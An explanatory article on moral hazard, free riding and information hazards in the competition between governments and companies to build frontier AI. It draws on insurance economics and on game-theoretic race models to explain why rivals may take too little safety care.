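# Moral hazard between states and firms in the international race to develop AI

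## What moral hazard means in a race to build AI

Moral hazard is the incentive to take more risk, or less care, because others bear part of the loss and cannot fully observe or control one's actions. The term comes from insurance, where it describes people who become careless about losses their insurer will pay for. Economists now apply it to almost any arrangement in which one party relies on actions by another that it cannot see.

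Moral hazard arises in several ways in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments fund these companies, buy from them and regulate them, and some see themselves as competing with other governments. Companies and governments all decide how much to test, how quickly to move and how much to tell outsiders. If something goes wrong, much of the damage may fall on people who took no part in those decisions.

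### From fire insurance to hidden action

Insurers used the term "moral hazard" long before economists did. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) traces its frequent use to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when private and social insurance were growing in Europe and the United States. The economic analysis began with Kenneth Arrow's 1963 paper, *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. Arrow wrote that the event a policy covers should ideally be outside the policyholder's control. In practice it never fully is, since carelessness affects the chance of a house fire and a patient's choice of doctor affects the medical bill. Arrow considered this a practical limit on insurance but still favoured much more of it.

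Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that full coverage might not be desirable. He argued that if patients seek more care once they have insurance, some medical expenses should stay uninsured. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes his view that such overuse is "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". The cost of one patient's extra treatment falls on the other policyholders, so no patient has a reason to hold back. Arrow conceded the point. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a company or a ministry can sincerely believe in safety and still take too little care because the costs fall on others.

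Suppose, for example, that a fire would cost a building's owner 1,000,000 and has a 2% chance of happening. An alarm costing 5,000 would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) from 20,000 to 10,000. An uninsured owner buys the alarm, because it saves 10,000 for 5,000. An owner with full insurance, whose premium does not depend on the alarm, would save nothing by buying it and so does not. The insurer's expected payout stays at 20,000, and the two parties together are 5,000 worse off than if the owner had bought the alarm.

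The owner does not benefit either. An insurer that expects no alarm must charge at least 20,000 to break even. If it could count on the alarm, it could charge 10,000, and the owner would pay 15,000 in total, including the alarm. The owner would therefore gladly promise to fit one, but an insurer that cannot check the promise has no reason to lower the premium.

The insurer can reduce this problem by inspecting the building and setting the premium accordingly, or by leaving part of the loss with the owner. If the owner bears a share *s* of any fire damage, the alarm saves the owner *s* × 10,000, which exceeds the alarm's price only when *s* is above one half. The deductible, the part of a claim that the policyholder pays, would therefore have to exceed 500,000, but a cautious owner bought insurance to avoid a loss of that size.

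Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave this trade-off its general form. He attributed the problem to the fact that people cannot write a contract that depends on an action they cannot observe. If monitoring is complete, a contract that penalises carelessness restores the best outcome, but otherwise the parties have to compromise between sharing risk and keeping up the incentive to take care. Holmstrom also showed, within his model, that any additional information about the action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. In theory, this supports using audits and incident reports even when they give much less than a full view.

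How much an inspector can learn depends on the kind of care. An insurance policy can specify the number of fire extinguishers in a building, as Parra and Winter point out, but a car insurance policy does not specify how attentively the customer must drive. Much of the care that goes into an AI model is closer to the driver's attention. An outsider can confirm that a company published a test result, but will find it much more difficult to judge how hard its staff tried to make the model misbehave. Inspectors also have their own incentives. Arrow observed that doctors act as a check for insurers by certifying that a patient needs treatment, but that nobody controls the doctors. An outside evaluator who depends on an AI company for access or fees is in a similar position.

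Hidden action takes a different form when several parties produce one result together, the subject of Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Members of the team see the total output but not one another's effort, as Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the article, puts the problem. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) states the condition compactly. Let output *Y* depend on the efforts *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, let member *i* pay a private cost *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ), and let that member receive a share *α*ᵢ of the output. The member stops adding effort where

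*α*ᵢ · ∂*Y*/∂*e*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ),

whereas the team as a whole would gain from more effort up to the point where ∂*Y*/∂*e*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ). One of four equal partners stops as soon as an extra hour costs that partner a quarter of what the hour adds for everyone. As long as effort stays hidden and the members divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it generally cures the shortfall. Holmstrom's remedy is a principal who runs an incentive scheme that does not balance the team's budget, for instance by collecting penalties that no member gets back. A national government can play that part for the companies on its territory. Nobody plays it for the governments of the United States and China.

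### Who acts, who bears the loss and what outsiders cannot see

An AI company chooses how long to test a model, when to release it and how well to guard it against theft, while the losses fall on the public, partly on customers and partly on people who never used the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, gives the example of systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, causing the victims psychological and social harm.

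The public can't see most of the care a company takes. Developers know which safety problems arose during development and how a model performed on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In May, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had recommended that companies be required to tell the government about certain severe risks, particularly from models they use only internally.

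Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, define moral hazard to include cases where insurance is only implicit, so the comparison with fire insurance can apply to these companies even though the public has not sold them a policy. A company that could cause more harm than its assets can pay for is implicitly insured, because the victims bear the rest of the loss. But some of what the public cannot see is also hidden from the company, since developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, as Bengio and colleagues note. A company that tests diligently and misses a danger has therefore not exploited anyone's ignorance.

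The relationship between a government and the companies it funds, buys from or oversees comes closest to the textbook case of moral hazard, because a contract or a law sets the terms. Economists call the party that relies on another's conduct the principal, usually the government here, and the other party the agent. The government suffers if a system fails in service or is stolen by a rival state, and it cannot directly observe how much work lies behind the company's assurances. The two sides may also dispute how much the government gets to see. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember and critic of the AI industry, who pointed to efforts by OpenAI to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents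 publicly. Opposition to an audit bill is weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful company may also dislike the cost or the drafting, but it could make careful companies harder to tell from careless ones if it succeeds.

The roles can also reverse. A government that leads a company to expect a rescue is itself insuring the company, and a ministry that has bought a model may use it in ways its maker cannot observe.

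When two governments race to build AI, each decides what rules to impose on its own developers, what risks to run in its military programmes and how much to disclose, and each may suffer from an accident that began in the other's territory. Neither can see the other's testing, internal capabilities or real tolerance for risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, and that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system if falling behind seemed unacceptable. This is a conjecture about how officials might reason, not a finding about what they now believe. The paper also warns that the least cautious party may determine the outcome for everyone. A government that does take care may be unable to prove it, like the owner with the alarm, and its problem is harder because no insurer sets a premium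 and no court enforces a promise.

### Neighbouring ideas

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If sparks from the unalarmed building burn down the house next door, the neighbour's loss is an externality, whether or not the owner has insurance. Parra and Winter distinguish moral hazard from externalities by whether the parties have a contract. An insurer has one with the careless owner, while a city usually has none with the factory that pollutes its river upstream. Pollution can also harm the city even when everyone sees the factory discharge its waste, whereas moral hazard depends on actions that others cannot see. In the insurance markets that Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) analyse, the inefficiency disappears if precautions are observable.

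Free riding means benefiting from precautions that others take while contributing less oneself. A company that relies on its rivals' published safety research and does none of its own is free riding, even if everybody knows it. Moral hazard and free riding overlap in Holmstrom's model of teams, where each member can shirk and still benefit from the others' work because nobody sees who shirked.

Adverse selection involves facts hidden before a contract is signed, while moral hazard involves actions hidden afterward. An owner who buys an insurance policy without mentioning wiring they know is faulty creates the first problem. The second arises if they stop checking the wiring once the policy is in force. Likewise, a developer might win a government contract while concealing a known flaw in its model, or might win it honestly and then cut back on testing. An examination before purchase could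 catch the flaw but would not prevent the later cuts.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The dilemma requires no insurance or secrecy. Two companies could cut their testing even if each could see the other doing it, because each correctly reasons that restraint would only give the market to its rival. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes such a race to the bottom, in which all companies end up spending less on safety than they would like while their relative positions hardly change. Hidden action makes the dilemma harder to escape. The companies could agree to keep testing, but if neither can observe the other's tests, each can break the agreement unnoticed.

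Writers on AI often use "moral hazard" loosely, for externalities and free riding in general. Parra and Winter give this usage some support by conceding that the contract test is tenuous. They reason that law and social norms together amount to a social contract to which everyone belongs, and on that view every externality is a moral hazard. But the loose usage makes it harder to see which remedy addresses which problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: discounting (the preference for earlier returns over later ones), the danger that one developer's speed imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A law that made a company pay for every harm it caused would deal with the danger to others but leave the prize in place. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in a 2016 model that the value of arriving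 first can weaken safety incentives. More inspection would not remove that value either, though it might make a promise of restraint believable.

### Incentives to hurry, for companies and for countries

Bengio and colleagues discuss these pressures as market failures. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and many potential harms from AI affect third parties. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

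The account of countries is similar but more tentative. Governments increasingly regard AI development as economically and strategically important, and they may face a trade-off between advancing their own industry and adopting safety measures that could slow it down, particularly if they perceive that other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Precautions that a rival government takes in secret don't change this perception, so two governments could both be careful and each still conclude that it is the only one.

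How far companies and governments act on these incentives is a separate question. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular dangerous capabilities trigger. Competition has evidently not eliminated all visible safety effort, although Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well such voluntary measures work over the long term. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes competitive pressure seriously but notes that competition does not always reduce safety. Liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the result, so anyone who claims an effect has to establish it in the particular setting.

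Differing national rules are not enough to show that governments are shifting risk onto one another. A government may decline to coordinate internationally solely because coordination limits sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can take years of negotiation among countries that want different things.

### Three reasons for withholding a model

Withholding means keeping a model, or knowledge of what it can do, from the public, rivals, allies or regulators. It can look the same from outside whatever the motive. A developer may withhold a model out of caution, fearing what others would do with it. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, rules out releasing any model that the company rates as high risk. This is close to the opposite of moral hazard, since the developer gives up revenue to spare other people a loss. A developer or a government may instead keep a model for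 its own use, or deny it to competitors, to gain an advantage. Or it may want to hide a fault, a dangerous capability or a broken commitment from a regulator, a customer or the public.

Bengio and colleagues list similar motives for secrecy about training data, the material a model learns from. Companies may legitimately want to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive edge or improve security, but they can also use secrecy to hide problematic practices, such as using unlicensed material. Secrecy about the models themselves raises the same difficulty with higher stakes, and one decision can serve all three purposes.

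A developer's actions after withholding a model offer some evidence of its motive. A developer that withholds a model out of caution can still tell a regulator what the tests found. One that withholds it for advantage will probably keep using it internally, where it may pose risks to outsiders who do not know about them. One that is concealing something has reason to avoid telling those who could object. OpenAI's mathematical announcement falls between these cases because the company disclosed part of what its unreleased model could do but did not release the model, and the disclosure alone does not show why.

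Even well-meant secrecy about capabilities does harm in a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises 2026 work by Drew Fudenberg and a co-author named Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace.

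## A model of two rivals whose safety depends on both

Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms, but other researchers have modelled races between countries in a similar way. A model can separate two dangers that usually occur together in real races, the danger from wanting to win and the danger from relying on someone else's precautions.

### When only the winner's care matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

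A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with no enmity (*e* = 0) does not mind who wins, while a team with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams compete and neither knows how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an organisation can know exactly what staff and money it has and still not know how hard AI is to build. Each team then settles on a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), or on complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.9, safety is 0.56 and the chance of a disaster is 44%.

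Both teams would prefer a race with complete safety, where each would win half the time and get an average payoff of 0.55, compared with 0.31 in the actual race. But if one team took every precaution, the other could gain by taking slightly fewer, so neither stays at complete safety. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, produced by the prize alone.

### When the loser's care matters too

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states building a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. In this version, the better performer is no longer certain to win, and the loser's precautions can now affect the chance of a disaster.

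If *k* is a state's performance, *x* − *s*, then the chance that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)]),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 5 and 98% when *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case, in which *m* is infinite and the smallest lead settles the matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high decisiveness when they are refining a technology they already understand.

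To account for the loser's safety, Emery-Xu and colleagues give it a weight of 1 − *γ* and the winner's safety a weight of *γ*. If state 1 wins, the chance of avoiding a disaster is *γs*₁ + (1 − *γ*)*s*₂. When *γ* is 1, only the winner's safety counts, and when it is 0.5, both count equally. They justify the change by noting that real races often involve a series of tests. The United States, for example, failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 before succeeding the following month. If every test carries some risk, the eventual loser has also been taking risks. A country that came second in AI would likewise have powerful systems, and could have tested them badly.

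The effect of *γ* is easiest to see when neither state knows its own capability. Both then face the same choice, pick the same *s* and have an even chance of winning. Suppose one considers adding a tiny amount of safety, *δ*.

In the half of cases where it wins, the extra care raises overall safety by *γδ*. In the other half, its extra care adds only (1 − *γ*)*δ*, and it values a safe outcome at only 1 − e because its rival has won. The average gain is therefore ½[*γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − e)]*δ*.

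The extra care also lowers the state's performance by *δ*, which reduces its chance of winning by E[*f*(*c*)]*δ*. Here *c* is the rival's capability adjusted for luck, *f* is the probability density of *c*, and E[*f*(*c*)] is the average of that density over the possible capabilities from 0 to *μ*. It measures how much a little more performance improves the odds. Whenever the state loses a race that it would have won, it gives up *s* and receives (1 − *e*)*s*, a loss of *es*. The cost of the extra care is therefore *es*E[*f*(*c*)]*δ*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

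*s* = min{1, [*γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*)] / (2*e*E[*f*(*c*)])}.

The published article writes E[*f*(*c*)] as [*F*(*μ*) − *F*(0)]/*μ*, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of *c*.

When *e* = 0.9 and E[*f*(*c*)] = 1, its value when *μ* is 1 and luck plays no part, the result depends on whose care counts. If only the winner's does, *s* is 1/1.8, or 0.56, and the chance of a disaster is 44%, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. If both states' care counts equally, *s* is 0.55/1.8, or 0.31, and the chance of a disaster is 69%. Although the states are no more hostile and the prize is no larger, each takes less care because part of the benefit now goes to making a rival's victory safer, and it hardly values that victory.

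Better relations would not remove this extra danger straight away, because enmity does not appear in the term containing *γ* when the formula is written as 1/(2*e*E[*f*(*c*)]) − (1 − *γ*)/(2E[*f*(*c*)]). At an enmity of 0.5, a race in which only the winner's care counts is completely safe, but one in which both rivals' care counts equally has a 25% chance of disaster. Enmity has to fall to 0.4 before that second race becomes completely safe.

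### Moral hazard and careless laggards

Emery, Park and Trager (2022) called this fall in safety a moral hazard effect in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the same work. They reasoned that a state bears all of the performance loss from its precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so it is tempted to free ride on the other's care. The published article instead calls the fall in safety a public-good effect and compares it with pollution control, where states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger share of the benefit that a state keeps when it cuts sulphur.

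The newer name fits the mathematics better. In equilibrium, each state correctly predicts how careful the other will be, but neither can make its own care conditional on the other's. Moral hazard is still a reasonable name for the problem in a real AI race, because governments can't observe each other's testing and so can't easily agree to be careful only if the other is. They are in a similar position to the partners in Holmstrom's teams.

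Giving weight to the loser's care also raises the danger through what Emery-Xu and colleagues call a selection effect, which is separate from any effect on incentives. Weaker states tend to take less care, because they need to cut corners to have a chance of winning. They also tend to lose, so their carelessness adds more to the danger when the loser's care counts.

A case with maximum enmity shows the two effects separately. Suppose that each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, that *μ* is 1 and that luck plays no part. If only the winner's care counts, the published formula gives *s* = *x*/2. The stronger state has an average capability of 2/3 and the weaker 1/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the chance of a disaster is 67%. If both states' care counts equally but neither changes its behaviour, average safety falls to 1/4 and the chance of a disaster rises to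 75%. This increase is due to selection, because the less careful loser now matters too. When the states do adjust their behaviour, each reduces its safety to *x*/3, and this moral hazard raises the chance of a disaster further, to 83%.

When enmity is somewhat lower, a weak state has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, because its care protects an outcome it values a little. The most reckless states are then the moderately capable ones, which are more likely to win.

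The two effects need different remedies. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest keeping laggards out of the race through technology-sharing agreements or payments. This would reduce the selection effect, but two equally capable states that stayed in would still take too little care because each would rely partly on the other.

### When publishing capabilities helps

Armstrong and colleagues also examined what happens when teams learn more about one another. A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is. With two teams, a team of capability *x* facing enmity *e* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to complete safety. If everyone knows both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by *e*. At an enmity of 0.9, a team with a lead of 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a team with a lead of 0.09 chooses only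 0.1. If the stronger team took any more care, its rival would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it.

For two teams with an enmity of 0.9, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

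Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information can do harm. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on how widely capabilities can vary. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, since otherwise a strong and careful team wins. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams with similar capabilities. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so making capabilities public eventually becomes more dangerous than keeping them private.

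The comparison also depends on luck, which matters more when *m* is lower. Suppose two states know they are equally capable, and the danger depends only on the winner's safety. A small gain in performance raises a state's chance of winning at a rate of *m*/4, and balancing this against the danger gives a safety level of *s* = 2/(*me*), where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.22 when *m* is 10, 0.44 when *m* is 5, and complete when *m* is 2. Publishing capabilities can therefore lead equal rivals to cut safety sharply in a decisive race, but it does much less harm when luck matters more. Publication also lets a weak state learn that it is far behind and that cutting corners will probably not help. If capabilities stay private, the weak state doesn't learn this and keeps cutting corners in the hope of winning.

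Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that publication is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their simulation with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, publication becomes more dangerous at about *m* = 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. This threshold is not general, since the top row of the table shows that with *μ* = 1, publication is slightly safer even when luck plays no part.

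Emery-Xu and colleagues advise disclosing capabilities early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and being more wary of disclosure late in a race. A government would find this advice hard to follow. The researchers concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and they judge it in past races by how sure officials and scientists sounded. The advice also reverses as a technology matures, and a government can't take back what it has already disclosed.

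In all of these models, "public information" means that each side knows how capable the other is, and both still choose their safety levels without being able to respond to each other. The results are therefore not an argument against audits or incident reports, which reveal something about how carefully a developer behaves. Holmstrom's finding that even imperfect information about an action can help both parties is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about capability can hurt them. In practice, though, a report on an AI model's dangerous capabilities will often reveal how advanced it is, so a regulator may not be able to get one kind of information without the other.

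### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with races from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 of them, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States behaved like a state that wrongly believes it is lagging, and that credible disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented the race.

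The later figures fit this account poorly. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered its lead, and fear of falling behind can't explain that part. The model is also about how much care rivals take, and a larger arsenal isn't necessarily a less carefully tested one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as their example of a dangerous race between states that know they are close. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, hurried the American programme. The first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the case of states that know they are far behind with countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which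 had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not run the risk of a race.

These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are a weak test of the model. Each combination of public or private information with a large or small gap has one main example, and the examples were chosen after their outcomes were known. Other explanations are also possible. For instance, countries without nuclear weapons had treaty benefits to protect and international retaliation to fear.

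Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident of success. Funding rose sharply, and the project went ahead with its first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable, but some worry remained. The timing fits the model, but they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was apparent, so competition with Germany was not the only cause of the risk-taking.

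### When a lagging state deploys too early

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that can wait for their engineers to learn more, whereas in the models so far a state makes only one choice. Each state advances at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can hold back, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level can deploy safely.

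In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state's decision to use the risky technology depends on how hostile it is to the leader and how far behind it is. A laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use the technology unless it catches up, because it does not mind losing enough to risk a disaster. A laggard that is not very capable also waits until it catches up, because it has too little chance of winning before then. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close behind deploys early, because it expects to lose if it waits and its technology is just good enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The leader may then deploy early as well, partly to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

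If that laggard catches up, the danger falls, because the state no longer needs to gamble to have a reasonable chance of winning. This is almost the opposite of what happens in Emery-Xu and colleagues' public race, where states take the least care when they are close. The difference comes largely from the option to wait. A government deciding whether to help a rival catch up or hold it back would therefore have to judge whether the rival thinks it has time to wait.

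Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Reducing the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore bring the laggard into the race and increase the overall danger. Further improvements would eventually lower it again.

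Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, in which people act more boldly because an action has become less likely to do harm. They distinguish it from moral hazard, in which people act more boldly because others will bear the harm. The two can look alike. A government that speeds up deployment after a breakthrough in safety research may be responding to a real reduction in risk rather than to the fact that other countries share the losses.

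Stafford and colleagues often find several possible equilibria and report the one with the lowest risk. Their results therefore describe races in which the two states settle on the safest stable behaviour, and real rivals might do worse.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

All three models have a single prize. This makes sense if the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI gains a lasting advantage over everyone else. If the advantages come gradually and the second country can copy the leader within months, winning each contest is worth less. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a form of low enmity. They argue that even bitter rivals would be unlikely to cut many corners over a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. But leaders act on what they believe about the prize. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world,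 and a government that agrees with him may race as the models predict even if he is wrong.

Enmity in the models is also the same for both sides and constant throughout the race. But one state may fear defeat much more than the other, and racing could make them more hostile. Higher enmity lowers safety in the formula, so a race that breeds hostility would become more dangerous than its initial level of enmity suggests. Joint projects or shared research might make the states less hostile. The models can compare a friendlier race with a more hostile one, but they do not explain how enmity changes during a race.

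Like Emery-Xu and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues assume that every unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. The objection is strong for ordinary reliability, since an army has little use for a drone that attacks the wrong targets. It is weaker for precautions against rare disasters, because a system can perform well for years without such precautions. The assumption therefore probably exaggerates the conflict between safety and winning for some kinds of safety, but not for all.

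The race in both models also happens only once, so neither state can punish carelessness later, build a reputation or make its restraint depend on the other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could play a different role if agreements were possible, because states could then respond to what they learned. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain partly supports this. A one-off race describes the last stage of a contest, when nobody expects another chance, better than it describes the years before.

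The assumption that each state is a single actor is the hardest to defend for AI. In the models, the party that chooses the level of safety also values national victory and suffers from a disaster. In the United States and China, companies do much of the testing, and a company cares about its own market share as well as its country's position. A government may want more safety than its companies provide and be unable to detect the shortfall. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to domestic politics when they let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. They suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. But each state in this version still makes one decision and carries it out. If a government cannot control how carefully its companies work, it cannot promise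 a rival a particular level of safety, even if both governments want to slow down.

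## Models and an experiment on races between several firms

Companies do much of the testing that a government would have to vouch for, so economists have also modelled AI races with companies as the players. Most of their results are theorems, which follow from the assumptions but do not show that real companies behave that way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also includes a calibration, with numbers chosen to fit a scenario. Only one of the studies below, an online experiment, observed people making choices.

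### Why more competitors can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety work, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the company down.

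A simplified race shows how the number of companies can affect the choice between safety and speed. Suppose that only the winner's safety matters and that a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A company with one equal rival wins half the time, and a company with nine equal rivals wins a tenth of the time, so safety work is 80% less valuable to the second company. Speed is only 64% less valuable to it, because going 1% faster adds about 0.25 percentage points to the first company's chance of winning and 0.09 points to the second's. The company with nine rivals therefore has more reason to move resources from safety to speed.

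Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies raises both the industry's total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, causes a catastrophe.

They also find a critical number of companies above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a company, but the companies race anyway. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner, that every company loses 200 in a catastrophe no matter who causes it, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 40%. The expected value of reaching AGI is then 60 − 80 = −20, and a company with no rivals would stop. But if four others are already racing, a company that stays out still expects to lose 80. If it joins as one of five equals, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects to lose 68. Even if its entry raised the chance of a catastrophe to 42%, it would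 expect to lose 72.4, which is still better than staying out.

Wioletta Dziuda gave the reason more briefly in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches: "Because other firms are racing." The school's article suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. An executive might also ask for regulation because it would burden smaller competitors, and the model can't be used to distinguish the two motives.

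*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result in a model where development is an investment and the company chooses when to make it. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies rush to deploy at an expected loss. The agreement between the two models is only modest support for this result, since both assume a large prize for the winner and a catastrophe that everyone shares.

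The effect of limiting resources such as computing power also depends on the critical number. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on both safety and speed. When there are many, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A regulator's limit on computing power could therefore help when the industry has many companies but do harm when it has few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government could do this at home but could not merge companies in a rival country.

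A company can also make the race safer by committing to a slower pace, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. This works only if they believe the commitment, which is hard when they can't see how the company divides its resources.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed. It would offer a safer route to AGI and could make private companies more cautious, but it would also add another competitor to the race. They find that such measures improve welfare in only some environments.

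The claim that more companies mean more danger also does not hold in every model. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), models players who each choose how much of an unsafe activity to engage in, without knowing the level at which it threatens everyone's survival. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger would need to know which of the two models is closer to the real industry.

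### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

A company may also hold a product back because it wants someone else to take the risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release an AI product now or later, without knowing whether it is safe. A company that releases early learns from experience whether its product is harmful and can then withdraw it, but can't undo the damage already done. If it waits, it can run a beta test, which is an imperfect test of safety before release. The first company to release gets a larger share of the market. The two products may also have the same faults, since many AI products derive from a few underlying models.

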